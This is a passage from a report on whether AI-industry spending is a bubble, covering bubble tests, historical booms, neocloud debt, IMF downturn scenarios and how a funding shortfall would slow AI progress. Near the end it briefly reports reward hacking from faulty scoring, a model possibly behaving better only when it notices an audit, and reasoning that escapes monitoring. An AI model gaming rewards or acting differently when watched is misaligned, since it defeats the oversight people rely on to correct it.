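Each price rise tends to make the next one bigger only if b is above zero, a pattern economists call explosive growth. The test, called SADF, fits the equation to longer and longer stretches of data and keeps the strongest evidence of explosive growth. It then checks whether chance alone would often produce a result that strong. A later version, GSADF, also varies the starting date, so it can find several bubbles in one series. The economist Peter Phillips and colleagues applied this kind of test to the rise of the Nasdaq index in the 1990s.

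Rapid growth in a company's business can produce the same result. Anthropic's revenue grew about 14-fold in a year, so a sensible estimate of its value might have risen explosively too. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing the ratio of price to revenue instead of the price.

A third method, the log-periodic power law, assumes that prices in a bubble rise faster and faster towards a particular date, with swings that become quicker as it approaches. In one version of the formula, the price rises by the same percentage in the last four months as in the twelve months before them. The full formula has seven adjustable numbers, so it can fit many price histories that aren't bubbles. Newer versions add measures of hype from news and social media, but a model trained on past bubbles may miss a new one or indicate one where there is none.

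*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* recommends combining these methods with measures of share sales and of whether capital spending will pay for itself. It proposes collecting prices, company accounts, private funding rounds and news coverage going back to 2018 or earlier, and testing each part of the industry separately. The paper doesn't carry out these tests, so its conclusion, "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics", is a judgement based on other people's published evidence.

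The paper assigns the most risk to privately owned labs, software companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects, and the least to leading chipmakers, which have large sales and high margins. The division was reasonable, but its categories proved too broad. It grouped the labs together, yet by that autumn investors were much more willing to fund Anthropic than OpenAI.

### Why a test can't recognise a good bet on a rare gain

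Suppose a share will be worth $1,000 if AI learns to do most intellectual work, and $20 if it doesn't. If the chance of success is 5%, the share is worth $69 on average. Buyers who pay that fair price will still see the share fall by 71% in 95% of cases, and almost everyone will then call it a bubble.

The price can also rise and fall like a bubble without anyone making a mistake. If good news raises the chance of success from 1% to 5%, the fair price goes from $30 to $69. If the technology then disappoints, the price drops to $20. In 2009, the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi made a similar case about technological revolutions, and *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* argues that this explanation fits AI better than simple mania does.

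The outcome won't settle the matter either. An investor who thinks the chance of success is 2%, rather than 5%, would value the share at $40 and call $69 a bubble. If AI disappoints, that would be almost no evidence about which estimate was right, because both investors thought failure was very likely, at 98% and 95%. Economists would need many similar bets to tell, and there has been only one AI boom.

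Past booms offer a rough guide. The economist Robin Greenwood and colleagues studied 40 cases in which the shares of an American industry had at least doubled within two years. In about half of them, the shares crashed by 40% or more in the next two years, but average returns after the run-ups were not unusually low. A steep rise is therefore a good sign of crash risk, though it gives little reason to expect a loss on average.

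This argument could justify almost any share price, but not much lending, because lenders don't share in the rare gain. A company that borrows 80% of a data centre's cost has to be able to repay the loan even if that gain never comes. If it could repay only in the 5% case, the lenders were wrong to make the loan, even if the shares were worth buying.

Adding up everybody's plans is often more informative than studying prices. In 1845, Britain's railways had revenue of £6.1 million, about 1.1% of national output. Investors hoped for a network of more than 20,000 miles within a few years. To earn as much per mile as the existing lines, that network would have needed revenue of about £50 million a year, or roughly 9% of output. People then had no statistics for national output, but Odlyzko argues that by mid-1846 they had enough information to see that their hopes were unrealistic. The science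 writer Dionysius Lardner published the key evidence that October, but investors ignored it.

The same check is less conclusive for AI. The planned data centres need trillions of dollars of revenue a year by about 2031, far more than existing products earn. But much of that revenue would have to come from work AI can't yet do, whereas people already understood the uses of railways.

### Useful technology, ruined investors and a halt in building

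Investors can lose money on something that makes the country richer. Suppose a railway costs £1 million and earns £25,000 a year, when the same money in government bonds would have earned £30,000. Its shareholders are £5,000 a year worse off. If passengers and merchants save £50,000 a year compared with coaches and canals, after paying their fares, the country is still £45,000 a year better off. Competition between AI labs could have the same effect, by passing most of the benefit to customers.

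A bubble is not necessarily a good way to pay for a network. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, asked Odlyzko and the bubble historians William Quinn and John Turner about the popular story of the railway boom, and found them "less sanguine". Fewer, better-planned lines might have given the country most of the benefit. The money and labour could also have gone to other things, and the families who lost their savings were not the ones who gained most from cheaper travel.

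The success of a technology, the fortunes of its investors and the pace of building can come in several combinations.

| Case | Was it useful? | Did investors lose? | Did building stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1830s | Yes | No, if they held on | No |
| British railways, 1840s | Yes | Yes | It slowed over five years |
| Thames Tunnel, finished in the 1840s | Yes | Yes, they lost everything | Only until the government lent money |
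| American telecoms, 1996–2002 | Yes, though much of it years later | Yes | Yes, abruptly |
| Latin American mines and loans, 1820s | Very little | Yes, nearly everything | Yes |

The Thames Tunnel cost more than three times its first estimate, and its shareholders got nothing back. But the method its engineers invented for digging under a river became the basis for later underwater tunnels. Similarly, an AI lab could go bankrupt after making discoveries that its rivals use for decades.

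Whether building stops depends more on how companies raise money than on whether the technology works. The railways of the 1840s kept growing for years after their share prices collapsed, because shareholders were legally required to keep paying instalments on their shares. Telecoms companies needed new loans to finish their networks, so building stopped soon after lenders lost confidence. Among AI companies, Alphabet could keep building through several bad years if it chose to, while a neocloud that has to borrow for each new site could stop within months.

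## What would follow if funding fell short?

A lab that can't raise enough money will usually cut its plans before it breaks a contract. In its July 2026 plan, OpenAI assumed it would use up $278 billion of cash by 2030. If investors supplied $100 billion less than that, OpenAI could drop some of the data centres it hadn't yet contracted for. Its suppliers would lose orders they had hoped for, but they would still collect the rent already under contract. Defaults begin only when the shortfall is larger than the spending a lab can still cancel.

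### How a missed payment could spread

Suppose a lab rents a whole data centre from a neocloud for $4 billion a year. The neocloud borrowed $7 billion of the site's $10 billion cost at 9% interest, and must repay the loan in equal parts over five years. Running the site costs $1.6 billion a year, which leaves $2.4 billion to pay the lenders. In the first year, the neocloud owes them $1.4 billion of the loan and $630 million of interest, or $2.03 billion in total. The loan also has a covenant, a condition the borrower must keep meeting, which requires the money left after running costs to be at least 1.1 times the payments due.

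If a lab runs out of money, it stops paying the neocloud that rents it computing power. The lab's shareholders lose first, and the neocloud has to join the other creditors in claiming what is left. If computing power is as scarce as it was in autumn 2026, the losses probably spread no further, because another lab will want the neocloud's site and may pay more for it. The neocloud is in much greater danger if demand for AI is weak everywhere and it has to accept a lower rent from the next tenant.

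| New rent | Left after running costs | What happens to the neocloud |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | $2.4bn | It meets its loan terms |
| 5% lower | $2.2bn | It breaches the covenant but can still pay |
| 10% lower | $2.0bn | It falls just short of the payments |
| 25% lower | $1.4bn | It falls $630m a year short |

A lender can demand more interest, more security or the whole loan back when a neocloud breaches a covenant, even if the neocloud hasn't missed a payment. Most lenders would rather wait if the borrower can still pay. Waiting helps less when rent has fallen by a quarter. To bring the first year's payments down to $1.4 billion, the lender would have to spread the loan over about nine years. The chips may stop earning money before then, which makes this much riskier than giving the owner of an office building more time.

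How far rents fall depends on how customers respond to lower prices. Suppose the failed lab used 10% of the world's AI computing, and all of it returns to the market. If each 1% cut in price raises use by 1.5%, rents have to fall by about 7% before other customers take up the spare capacity. Neoclouds like this one that were looking for tenants would breach their covenants but could still make their debt payments. If each 1% cut raises use by only 0.75%, rents have to fall by 13%, and those neoclouds couldn't make their payments. Neoclouds with financially sound tenants on fixed contracts would be safe until those contracts ended.

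If the lender sells the site, the neocloud's owners lose their $3 billion. Banks, insurers or private credit funds lose whatever part of the debt the sale doesn't cover. The buyer will probably keep the chips running. If it pays half the original price, it can charge about 30% less than the old owner and earn the same return, because the chips and building account for 60% of the rent. This pushes down the rents that other neoclouds can charge, and some of them may then default. A buyer that needed the chips for its own work, as Alphabet might, would help to stop the fall in rents.

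Cloud companies would lose some of their contract backlog. If OpenAI still made up 45% of Microsoft's $677 billion backlog and halved its commitments, about $150 billion of that backlog would disappear. Microsoft wouldn't lose any cash immediately, and its other businesses could pay for the data centres until it found new tenants. Oracle has much less room to absorb such a loss, because its credit rating is already at the lowest investment grade.

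Chip orders can fall sharply even if nobody uses less AI. When computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, buyers add 150% of the existing stock each year. If they decide that 50% growth is enough, they need only a third of the computing power they had planned to add, which is about 17% less than they added the year before. Since each dollar buys roughly 1.37 times as much computing as it did a year earlier, their spending on chips would fall by about 39% from the previous year.

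Nvidia can pass some of this loss on to its suppliers by cutting orders, but TSMC and the memory makers can't cancel factories they have already built. Data centre owners would eventually need to replace old chips, which would limit the fall in demand unless they were also closing data centres.

This chain of events had not started by late November 2026. The Bank of England found that spillovers between markets had been limited, despite repeated swings in what investors expected AI companies to earn. It also warned that the new links between borrowers, lenders and suppliers made stress increasingly likely to spread.

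### A lab's choices before it defaults

Amodei's imaginary lab owes $100 billion a year for computing and uses half of that computing for training. If prices fall by half, its revenue is $75 billion, so it is $25 billion short even before it pays its staff. The table shows what it could do about the shortfall.

| Choice | What it would take to close the gap | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Cut training | Sublet all its research computing at half price | They get cheap chips, and later its customers |
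| Raise prices | Charge a third more without losing any use | They can take its customers or raise their own prices |
| Renegotiate | Persuade suppliers to accept a quarter less | They will ask for the same discount |
| Sell shares cheaply | Sell 9% of the company at a valuation of $250bn | Their own shares may look too expensive |
| Merge | Find a partner with at least $25bn a year to spare | They have one competitor fewer, but a stronger one |
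| Seek state help | Obtain a grant, loan or large government order | They face a subsidised competitor |

Raising prices is the least promising of these options when rivals have spare capacity. If the lab charges 10% more and loses 5% of its business, its revenue rises by only $3.4 billion. If it loses 15%, its revenue falls by $4.9 billion and its costs barely fall, because it still owes rent on the idle chips. A lab could charge more to customers who depend on features they can't get elsewhere, but probably not to everyone.

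Whether suppliers will renegotiate depends on what others would pay for the capacity. If they could rent it out for only $70 billion, they would do better to accept $75 billion from the lab than to let it fail. That $75 billion is all the lab's revenue, so the lab would still need money for salaries. During a shortage, suppliers would have no reason to renegotiate, but the lab could sublet its chips at a good price. A lab in trouble can therefore usually either renegotiate or sublet.

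Selling shares cheaply is the safest option for a lab's suppliers, since it brings in cash and leaves every contract in place. Existing shareholders pay for it, including employees, and a rival can offer the lab's best employees shares that are still rising. If the lab has the same funding gap the next year, it has to sell again, probably for less. Investors will therefore want to know how the losses will end before they buy at any price.

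If funding fell short, a merger could help end a lab's losses. With fewer competitors, the remaining labs could earn higher margins, and the combined company would need to train only one leading model. Competition authorities might object for those reasons, although they may be more lenient if the alternative is bankruptcy. A hyperscaler that already owns part of the lab and rents it chips would be an obvious buyer.

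The case for state help is weakest when only one lab is failing. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the American government might guarantee loans for AI chips. Altman then said that OpenAI didn't want guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that the country had at least five leading AI companies and others would replace one that failed. That argument wouldn't work if all of them ran short of money at once. A government that relied on AI for defence might then step in to keep the service running, which it could do without rescuing the shareholders.

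### Official estimates of an AI downturn

In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, combined with tighter credit, would lower global growth by 0.4 percentage points, according to the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026).

Share prices matter more to the economy than they did in the telecoms collapse. The IMF put the value of American shares at 226% of the country's output, compared with 132% in 2001. Suppose shares fall by 20% and shareholders cut their yearly spending by two cents for each dollar they lose. Spending would then fall by about 0.9% of output, compared with 0.5% in 2001.

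The IMF's October 2026 scenario is much worse. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes investors losing confidence after AI disappoints or AI companies earn far less than expected. American investment falls, Asian exports suffer, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. Global growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower as a result. The IMF stressed that the scenario was not a forecast and didn't say how likely it was.

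The world economy would probably still grow. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that the IMF's main forecast was growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. If growth in 2028 would otherwise have matched 2027's, the scenario would reduce it by 1.3 points, to 2.1%. The main forecast already assumes that the AI boom will moderate, so the 1.3 points reflect a collapse rather than an ordinary slowdown.

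Lower spending on data centres can't easily account for a loss of 1.3% of world output. That would be about $1.8 trillion in 2028, when world output should be about $138 trillion. Even if AI investment had reached $1.5 trillion a year and then halved, the direct loss would be $750 billion. More than half of the damage would therefore have to come from indirect effects, such as shareholders spending less after losing money and other companies paying more to borrow.

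Countries that grew mainly by selling equipment to data centres would suffer far more than the average, because they would lose those sales just as world demand for their other exports weakened. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were over 80% higher than a year earlier, and Japan's were a fifth higher. Kurtenbach reports that 32 countries accounted for 95% of the world's growth in October, down from 54 in April.

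Losses could also reach countries that make no chips. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, warned that a correction could spread through the AI industry's debts and circular deals, and that foreign holders of AI shares and bonds would bear some of the losses. But she also estimated, in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026), that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth for a decade. One year of the collapse scenario would cancel between two and three years of that gain.

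Central banks have concentrated on how losses would spread. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that AI companies keep adding debt while circular financing makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is. Lenders who can't judge demand may refuse good borrowers along with bad ones after the first large default. The Bank of England added that rising public debt has left governments less able to respond to a shock.

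The IMF also modelled a case in which AI works as hoped but chipmakers and other suppliers can't keep up with demand. Inflation and interest rates then rise, and growth weakens until the productivity gains arrive. Weak neoclouds could fail in that case too, since they need to borrow before those gains reach them.

### Would AI progress slow down?

AI improves partly through more computing power and partly through better algorithms, the methods developers use to train models. Suppose that each year the computing used for training triples and better algorithms make each operation six times as useful. What researchers call effective compute would then grow 18-fold a year. If the computing used for training stopped growing, effective compute would still grow sixfold a year.

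Each doubling of effective compute tends to bring a roughly similar improvement, so the right way to compare the two rates is with logarithms:

> share of the previous pace = log 6 ÷ (log 3 + log 6) = 62%

By this simple calculation, AI would keep almost two-thirds of its pace with no new computing. The sixfold figure comes from the method in Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the abilities of many models and the difficulty of many tests on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Epoch AI's *Capabilities index* combines such a scale with estimates of training compute, and shows that developers need about a sixth as much compute each year as the year before to reach the same ability.

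Other estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. A 2024 paper covering models from 2012 to 2023 put it at threefold a year, which would lower the answer from 62% to 50%. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it at between 16-fold and 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, which would raise the answer to 72–79%. But that range measures how quickly the computing needed to match an existing model's ability falls. Developers who are catching up can often learn from the leading model, so progress at the frontier is probably slower.

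Anthropic's evidence supports a large role for algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published figures on its models in response to similar ones from OpenAI. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the figures, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, including some that were the best available. Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in any single training run.

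A lab would still need a lot of money. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because labs need so much of it to test ideas, produce artificial training data and do reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. A funding shortfall would therefore slow the search for better algorithms, whereas the simple sum is based on that search continuing as before.

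### When better algorithms also need computing

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which experiments are the only source of better algorithms. Each improvement can make the next one harder to find, so a lab has to keep increasing its research compute to improve its algorithms at a steady rate. If growth in compute halves, the rate of progress eventually halves too. If compute stops growing, progress gradually slows toward zero.

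The model leaves out researchers, who also matter. A formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses, includes both:

> speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a lab halves its research compute but keeps the same amount of labour from people and AI, software progress slows by about 27%. It slows by less than half because researchers can choose their experiments more carefully.

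Combining the two models shows what happens over time if compute freezes. The table assumes that, before the freeze, labour and research compute were both tripling every year and algorithms were improving sixfold a year. It also assumes that a lab that doubles its research effort finds improvements of the same difficulty twice as fast.

| What happens when compute stops growing | Pace at first | After one year | After two years |
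|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms keep improving sixfold a year | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| AI does all the research, and better algorithms let the same chips do more of it | 62% | 56% | 51% |
| Research labour keeps tripling every year | 62% | 45% | 39% |
| Research labour stops growing too | 62% | 30% | 19% |

The bottom row is the most natural guess for a lab that has run out of money, since it would stop hiring and the AI systems doing its research need chips to run on. The outcome is so uncertain because, in the row where AI does all the research, better algorithms produce more research, which produces better algorithms. If improvements were only slightly easier to find than the table assumes, progress would speed up even with a fixed number of chips. People call this possibility a software-only singularity. Whitfill and colleagues' model excludes it by leaving out labour.

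METR, a research group that tests AI agents, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the previous year and that AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that the share is below half, because Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power. If Tadepalli is right, a shortage of money would slow Anthropic more than METR's estimate implies.

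Small experiments may also be a poor substitute for large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested important innovations from 2012 to 2023 on small models. Earlier research had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient over those years, but the tested innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. One explanation is that many methods work much better in large training runs. If so, a lab that could afford only small runs would miss much of the benefit, and might reject a good idea because it looked useless in a small test.

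In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that this would slow progress under fixed compute. He thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure their algorithmic gains every few months, and their training runs change little in size over that time. That is a guess, and he asks the companies to publish the data that would settle it.

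### How long a delay could be

Whitfill and colleagues also forecast how slower growth in compute would affect what AI agents can do. They used METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the software tasks that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

They then used OpenAI's 2025 projection of its computing budget, in which growth slows after about 2028. Agents that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend in compute continued. For agents that succeed 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years. Harder goals would be delayed more because a smaller share of the remaining progress happens before the slowdown.

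These delays are forecast under a plan in which OpenAI keeps buying more computing power every year, so a real shortage of money could cause longer ones. But the evidence for the forecasting model is thin. Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and found that time horizons rose fairly steadily with training compute. This supports the idea that a larger model is more capable when its developer uses the same methods. The comparison doesn't test whether better methods depend on research compute, an assumption that heavily affects the forecast of a slowdown.

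The world's computing power would keep growing even if spending fell. At the current pace, chips from the latest year make up about 60% of the total. If companies halved their chip budgets and each dollar bought 1.37 times as much computing as the year before, the total would still grow by about 41% in the next year, not counting any old chips they retired. AI progress would then run at 79% of its previous pace by the simple sum, or at 38% in the long run by Whitfill and colleagues' rule.

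The public would probably notice the slowdown late, because labs could keep releasing better models for months after the money for new research had run out. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models in August, September and November 2026 that were stronger than Fable 5.2, its best released model. The November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

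The failure of one lab might not slow progress at the frontier at all. A richer rival could rent the failed lab's chips cheaply, hire its researchers, and run larger experiments than either lab could before. Some research would stop, and the rival would feel less pressure to hurry, but total computing would be unchanged. Progress is at much greater risk if the whole industry cuts its chip orders.

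### More time, but less money for caution

Slower progress would give researchers more time to learn how to control advanced AI. Labs have already begun to seek this time. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (making AI behave as its developers intend). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs stop at agreed limits until they understand their models better. Kaplan wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", in which AI builds better AI with nobody in control.

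A shortage of money would slow every lab that depends on investors, even if the labs never agreed to slow down. It would also slow safety research, because labs run that research on the same chips as everything else. A lab that had to choose between serving a paying customer and running a safety experiment would have a strong reason to serve the customer.

A lab short of money would also find it harder to afford voluntary delays. Suppose a new model would raise a lab's revenue from $80 billion a year to $96 billion. Delaying its release by six weeks would cost the lab about $1.8 billion in revenue. That is around 1% of what Anthropic had in savings after its share sale, but almost a fifth of the savings of a lab with $10 billion left.

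Cheaper training methods may carry their own risks. Kaplan warned that labs would turn to smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning if they limited only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A lab that could no longer afford to pretrain large models might do the same. Anthropic runs thousands of environments for reinforcement learning, and a scoring mistake in even one can teach a model to seek a high score instead of doing what people want.

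Kaplan supported this with audits of four Claude models that had gone through the later stages of training together. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, and the scores fell as the models got larger, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only during the audit. OpenAI has found that models with stronger pretraining can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. So it is unclear whether smaller models would be more dangerous overall.

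Less caution could in turn make money harder to find. Georgieva lists cyberattacks and unsettling incidents with advanced models among the events that could destroy investors' confidence in AI. A lab that skipped tests to release a model sooner might cause such an incident, and investors could then withdraw from its more careful rivals too.

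## Which figures would show early where spending is heading?

Bond prices can fall within hours of bad news, but a company may take a year or two to write down an idle data centre in its accounts. The table lists ten figures, roughly in the order they would change. The thresholds are rough estimates.

| Figure | Who publishes it, and when | Latest reading | Points to equilibrium | Points to a shortfall |
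|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing costs of weak and strong companies | Bond markets, daily | CoreWeave above 16% (Nov 6, 2026); average investment-grade spread just under 0.8 points (late Nov) | CoreWeave back near 10%, strong companies' spreads steady | Strong companies' spreads double |
| Rent for an H100 | Price trackers, daily or weekly | $2.74 an hour (mid-Oct 2026) | About $2.70 even when new chips are plentiful | Below about $2.20 |
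| AI debt sold each month | Banks and data firms, monthly | $80bn (Nov 1–29, 2026) | Falls because companies' own cash covers more | Near September's $23bn with spending plans unchanged |
| Cancelled or delayed data centres | Data Center Watch, quarterly | $64bn halted (Q3 2026) | Few sites lack tenants or loans | Developers blame missing tenants or loans |
| Spending plans of the four largest spenders | Company results, quarterly | $720–740bn for 2026 (Oct 2026) | Growth slows to match revenue | Cuts while customers still want more capacity |
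| The four's capital expenditure as a share of operating cash | Company results, quarterly | About 114% (Q3 2026) | Below 100% by 2029 | Still above 120% in 2028 |
| Revenue per compute dollar | Anthropic's accounts, quarterly | $1.72 (Q3 2026) | Steady above $1.40 | Below $1.40 for several quarters |
| Lab revenue against compute bills falling due | Anthropic's accounts, quarterly | $80bn a year (Oct 2026) against $69.8bn due by Sept 2027 | Revenue grows faster than the bills | The bills grow faster than revenue |
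| Labs' share of cloud backlogs | Cloud companies, occasionally | OpenAI about 45% of Microsoft's (Jan 2026) | Falls as other customers sign | Rises, or a lab renegotiates |
| Write-downs and assumed chip lives | Company accounts, mostly yearly | Alphabet assumes about six years (Oct 2026) | Little change | Large write-downs, or lives of four years or less |

Backlogs and write-downs are poor early warnings. A contract stays in the backlog until somebody cancels or renegotiates it, and a company writes down a building only after it has evidence of a loss.

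### Borrowing costs and loan terms

The average investment-grade company's spread, the extra interest it pays to borrow compared with the government, was just under 0.8 percentage points in late November 2026, according to *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026). Matt Brill manages bond portfolios at Invesco, an investment firm that may own AI companies' debt. According to 第一财经's *美联储发布重磅报告* (2026), the Federal Reserve reported that month that investment-grade spreads had hardly changed since its previous report, while riskier companies' spreads had risen slightly.

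The gap between CoreWeave's yield and the average strong company's was more than ten percentage points in November. It would be a good sign if the gap closed because CoreWeave's yield fell, but a very bad one if it closed because strong companies had to pay more too. The average covers companies of every kind, so it would be slow to show a problem at the hyperscalers. The cost of insuring their debt is a better guide. It had already jumped for Meta and Oracle by late October, according to *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* (董, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report.

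Loan terms can tighten before interest rates rise. Brill says investors have begun to prefer finished data centres to ones under construction, and want faster repayment, stronger leases and more collateral. A neocloud that borrows $7 billion at 9% owes $2.03 billion in the first year if it repays the principal in equal parts over five years. If it has to repay over four years, it owes $2.38 billion in the first year, or 17% more, at the same interest rate.

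Monthly debt sales show whether AI companies are managing to borrow. They sold $80 billion of debt in the first 29 days of November 2026, more than in any other month of the year except June, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). Morgan Stanley counted $23 billion for September. Comparing the two sources is reasonable because 金融界's June figure of $115 billion is close to Morgan Stanley's $113 billion. Morgan Stanley seems to have been right to call the autumn slowdown a pause.

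Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach about minus $200 billion in 2027, or minus $17 billion a month. If AI borrowing fell back to $23 billion a month and the hyperscalers borrowed enough to cover this shortfall, only $6 billion a month would be left for neoclouds, labs and developers.

### Rents for old and new chips

Rents show whether customers still want the computing power that companies have already built. An H100 that costs $40,000 has to rent for about $2.69 an hour to break even over five years. An owner who borrowed 70% of the cost at 9% over five years needs about $2.17 an hour to cover running costs and the first year's loan payments. Below about $1.07, the rent doesn't even cover running costs, so the owner would lose less by switching the chip off.

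In October 2025, renting a chip on a one-year contract cost only $1.70 an hour. An owner with such a loan would have fallen short if all its chips had been rented at that price, so the lower thresholds are plausible.

A fall in H100 rents could mean that the chips are getting old or that there is a glut, and rents for newer chips help to show which. If H100 rents fall while B200 rents hold up, customers are moving to better chips. If both fall for several months, there is probably too much computing power. EconoTimes reported that in the week to November 28, 2026, rents for the H100, H200 and B200 all rose, while the rent for the newer B300 fell by 5.7% to $10.85 an hour. A one-week fall in the rent for one chip is weak evidence of a glut.

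GPU rental prices need to be tracked with the same measure over time. 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reports that the neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand price for an H100 by 17%, from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour, on October 1, 2026. Two weeks later, an index of actual neocloud transactions stood at $2.74. Comparing Nebius's September price with the October index would make it look as if rents had fallen by 29%.

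### Whether labs can pay their computing bills

Revenue per dollar spent on compute shows whether a lab's customers pay for its computing, including the computing used for research. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $1.72 per compute dollar. It needed about $1.37 to break even, because its other costs, excluding share-based pay and donations, took about 27% of revenue and left about 73 cents of each dollar for compute.

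A fall in this figure is not always bad. A lab that rents a large new data centre pays for it at once, but may need several months to find enough customers to use it fully. Two or three quarters of decline would be more worrying, especially if the lab had stopped saying it was short of capacity.

The bills due each year are a harder test because a lab can't easily cut them. Anthropic has promised to buy $69.8 billion of compute in the year to September 2027. If its other costs stay at about $18 billion a year, it needs $88 billion of revenue that year to cover both, which is only 10% more than its annualised revenue in October. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, it needs an average of $134 billion a year.

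Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October. If it kept growing by the same percentage each quarter, it would reach $134 billion around June 2027, several months before the larger bills begin. But Anthropic is still signing contracts, so the figures for both revenue and bills need updating every quarter.

### How much of their cash the largest companies spend

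Capital expenditure as a share of operating cash flow shows how much the largest companies depend on outside money. In the third quarter of 2026, it was about 122% at Alphabet and 106% at Meta. The Meta figure is calculated from the operating cash flow that 王 gives. Companies publish these numbers about a month after each quarter ends.

A single quarter can include unusual payments, such as Alphabet's European fine, so a twelve-month total is more reliable. By Fitzgerald's count, the four largest spenders had combined free cash flow of $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. It had been $151 billion in the twelve months to June and $209 billion a year earlier. Another fall as large as the last one would take the total below zero by the end of 2026.

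If the five hyperscalers spend $1.2 trillion in 2027, as Goldman Sachs expects, and have the free cash flow that Brill predicts, their spending will be about 120% of their operating cash flow. A ratio near 120% that year would therefore match these forecasts, but if it were still that high in 2028, the recovery that Brill expects would be late.

The reason the ratio falls matters as much as the size of the drop. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If it does and the ratio drops, revenue is catching up with spending. If cloud growth slows to 20% and the ratio drops only because Amazon has cancelled projects, the company may be avoiding a shortfall, but customers aren't paying for the build-out.

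### Good and bad news that isn't

When a company spends less than planned, its revenue forecast is a good check on the reason. Microsoft lowered its spending guidance in October 2026 because of late deliveries, though the cut looked like caution. It expected Azure's growth to rise from 48% to 49–50% in the next quarter, which would be odd if it had lost confidence in demand.

Annualised revenue is easy to misunderstand because a company usually calculates it by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve or a recent quarter's by four. In autumn 2026, Sacra's numbers were consistent with three very different figures for Anthropic's yearly revenue.

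| Measure of Anthropic's revenue | Amount |
|---|---|
| The twelve months to September 2026 | $35bn |
| The third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four | $68bn |
| Annualised revenue at the end of October 2026 | $80bn |

The largest figure is the most useful for estimating the next few months' revenue, as long as customers keep spending. But a company can inflate it by choosing an unusually good month or including payments that won't recur. OpenAI's large downward revision in September 2026 gave its investors reason to be suspicious. Quarterly accounts show older revenue but are much harder to manipulate.

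Debt totals can change just because borrowers switch to a different kind of debt. According to EconoTimes, the Federal Reserve's measure counts public bonds and one common type of private sale to large investors, but not other private placements. If a data-centre developer replaced a $5 billion bond sale with one of these uncounted placements, the Fed's figure would be $5 billion lower even though the developer had borrowed the same amount.

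Surveys of investors can also seem more alarming than they are. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout*, reports that 87% of the people the Fed surveyed in September and October named AI as an important risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May. The Fed asked only 23 people, and people can name a risk they think is unlikely.

### Four combinations of demand and money

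Telling a lack of customers from a lack of funding takes more than one figure. Rents and revenue per dollar spent on computing mainly measure demand, while strong companies' credit spreads and monthly debt sales mainly measure the supply of funding. The grid shows what these figures would look like together.

| | Money is plentiful | Money is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Demand is strong | Rents hold up, debt sales are high and spreads are low | Rents rise, debt sales fall and spreads rise |
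| Demand is weak | Rents fall, but debt sales stay high and spreads stay low | Rents and debt sales fall, and spreads rise |

When demand is strong and money is plentiful, companies keep building as fast as they can get chips and power. Spending can then approach equilibrium if its growth slows gradually and revenue catches up. But companies may mistake a temporary shortage for a permanent one and order too much for later years.

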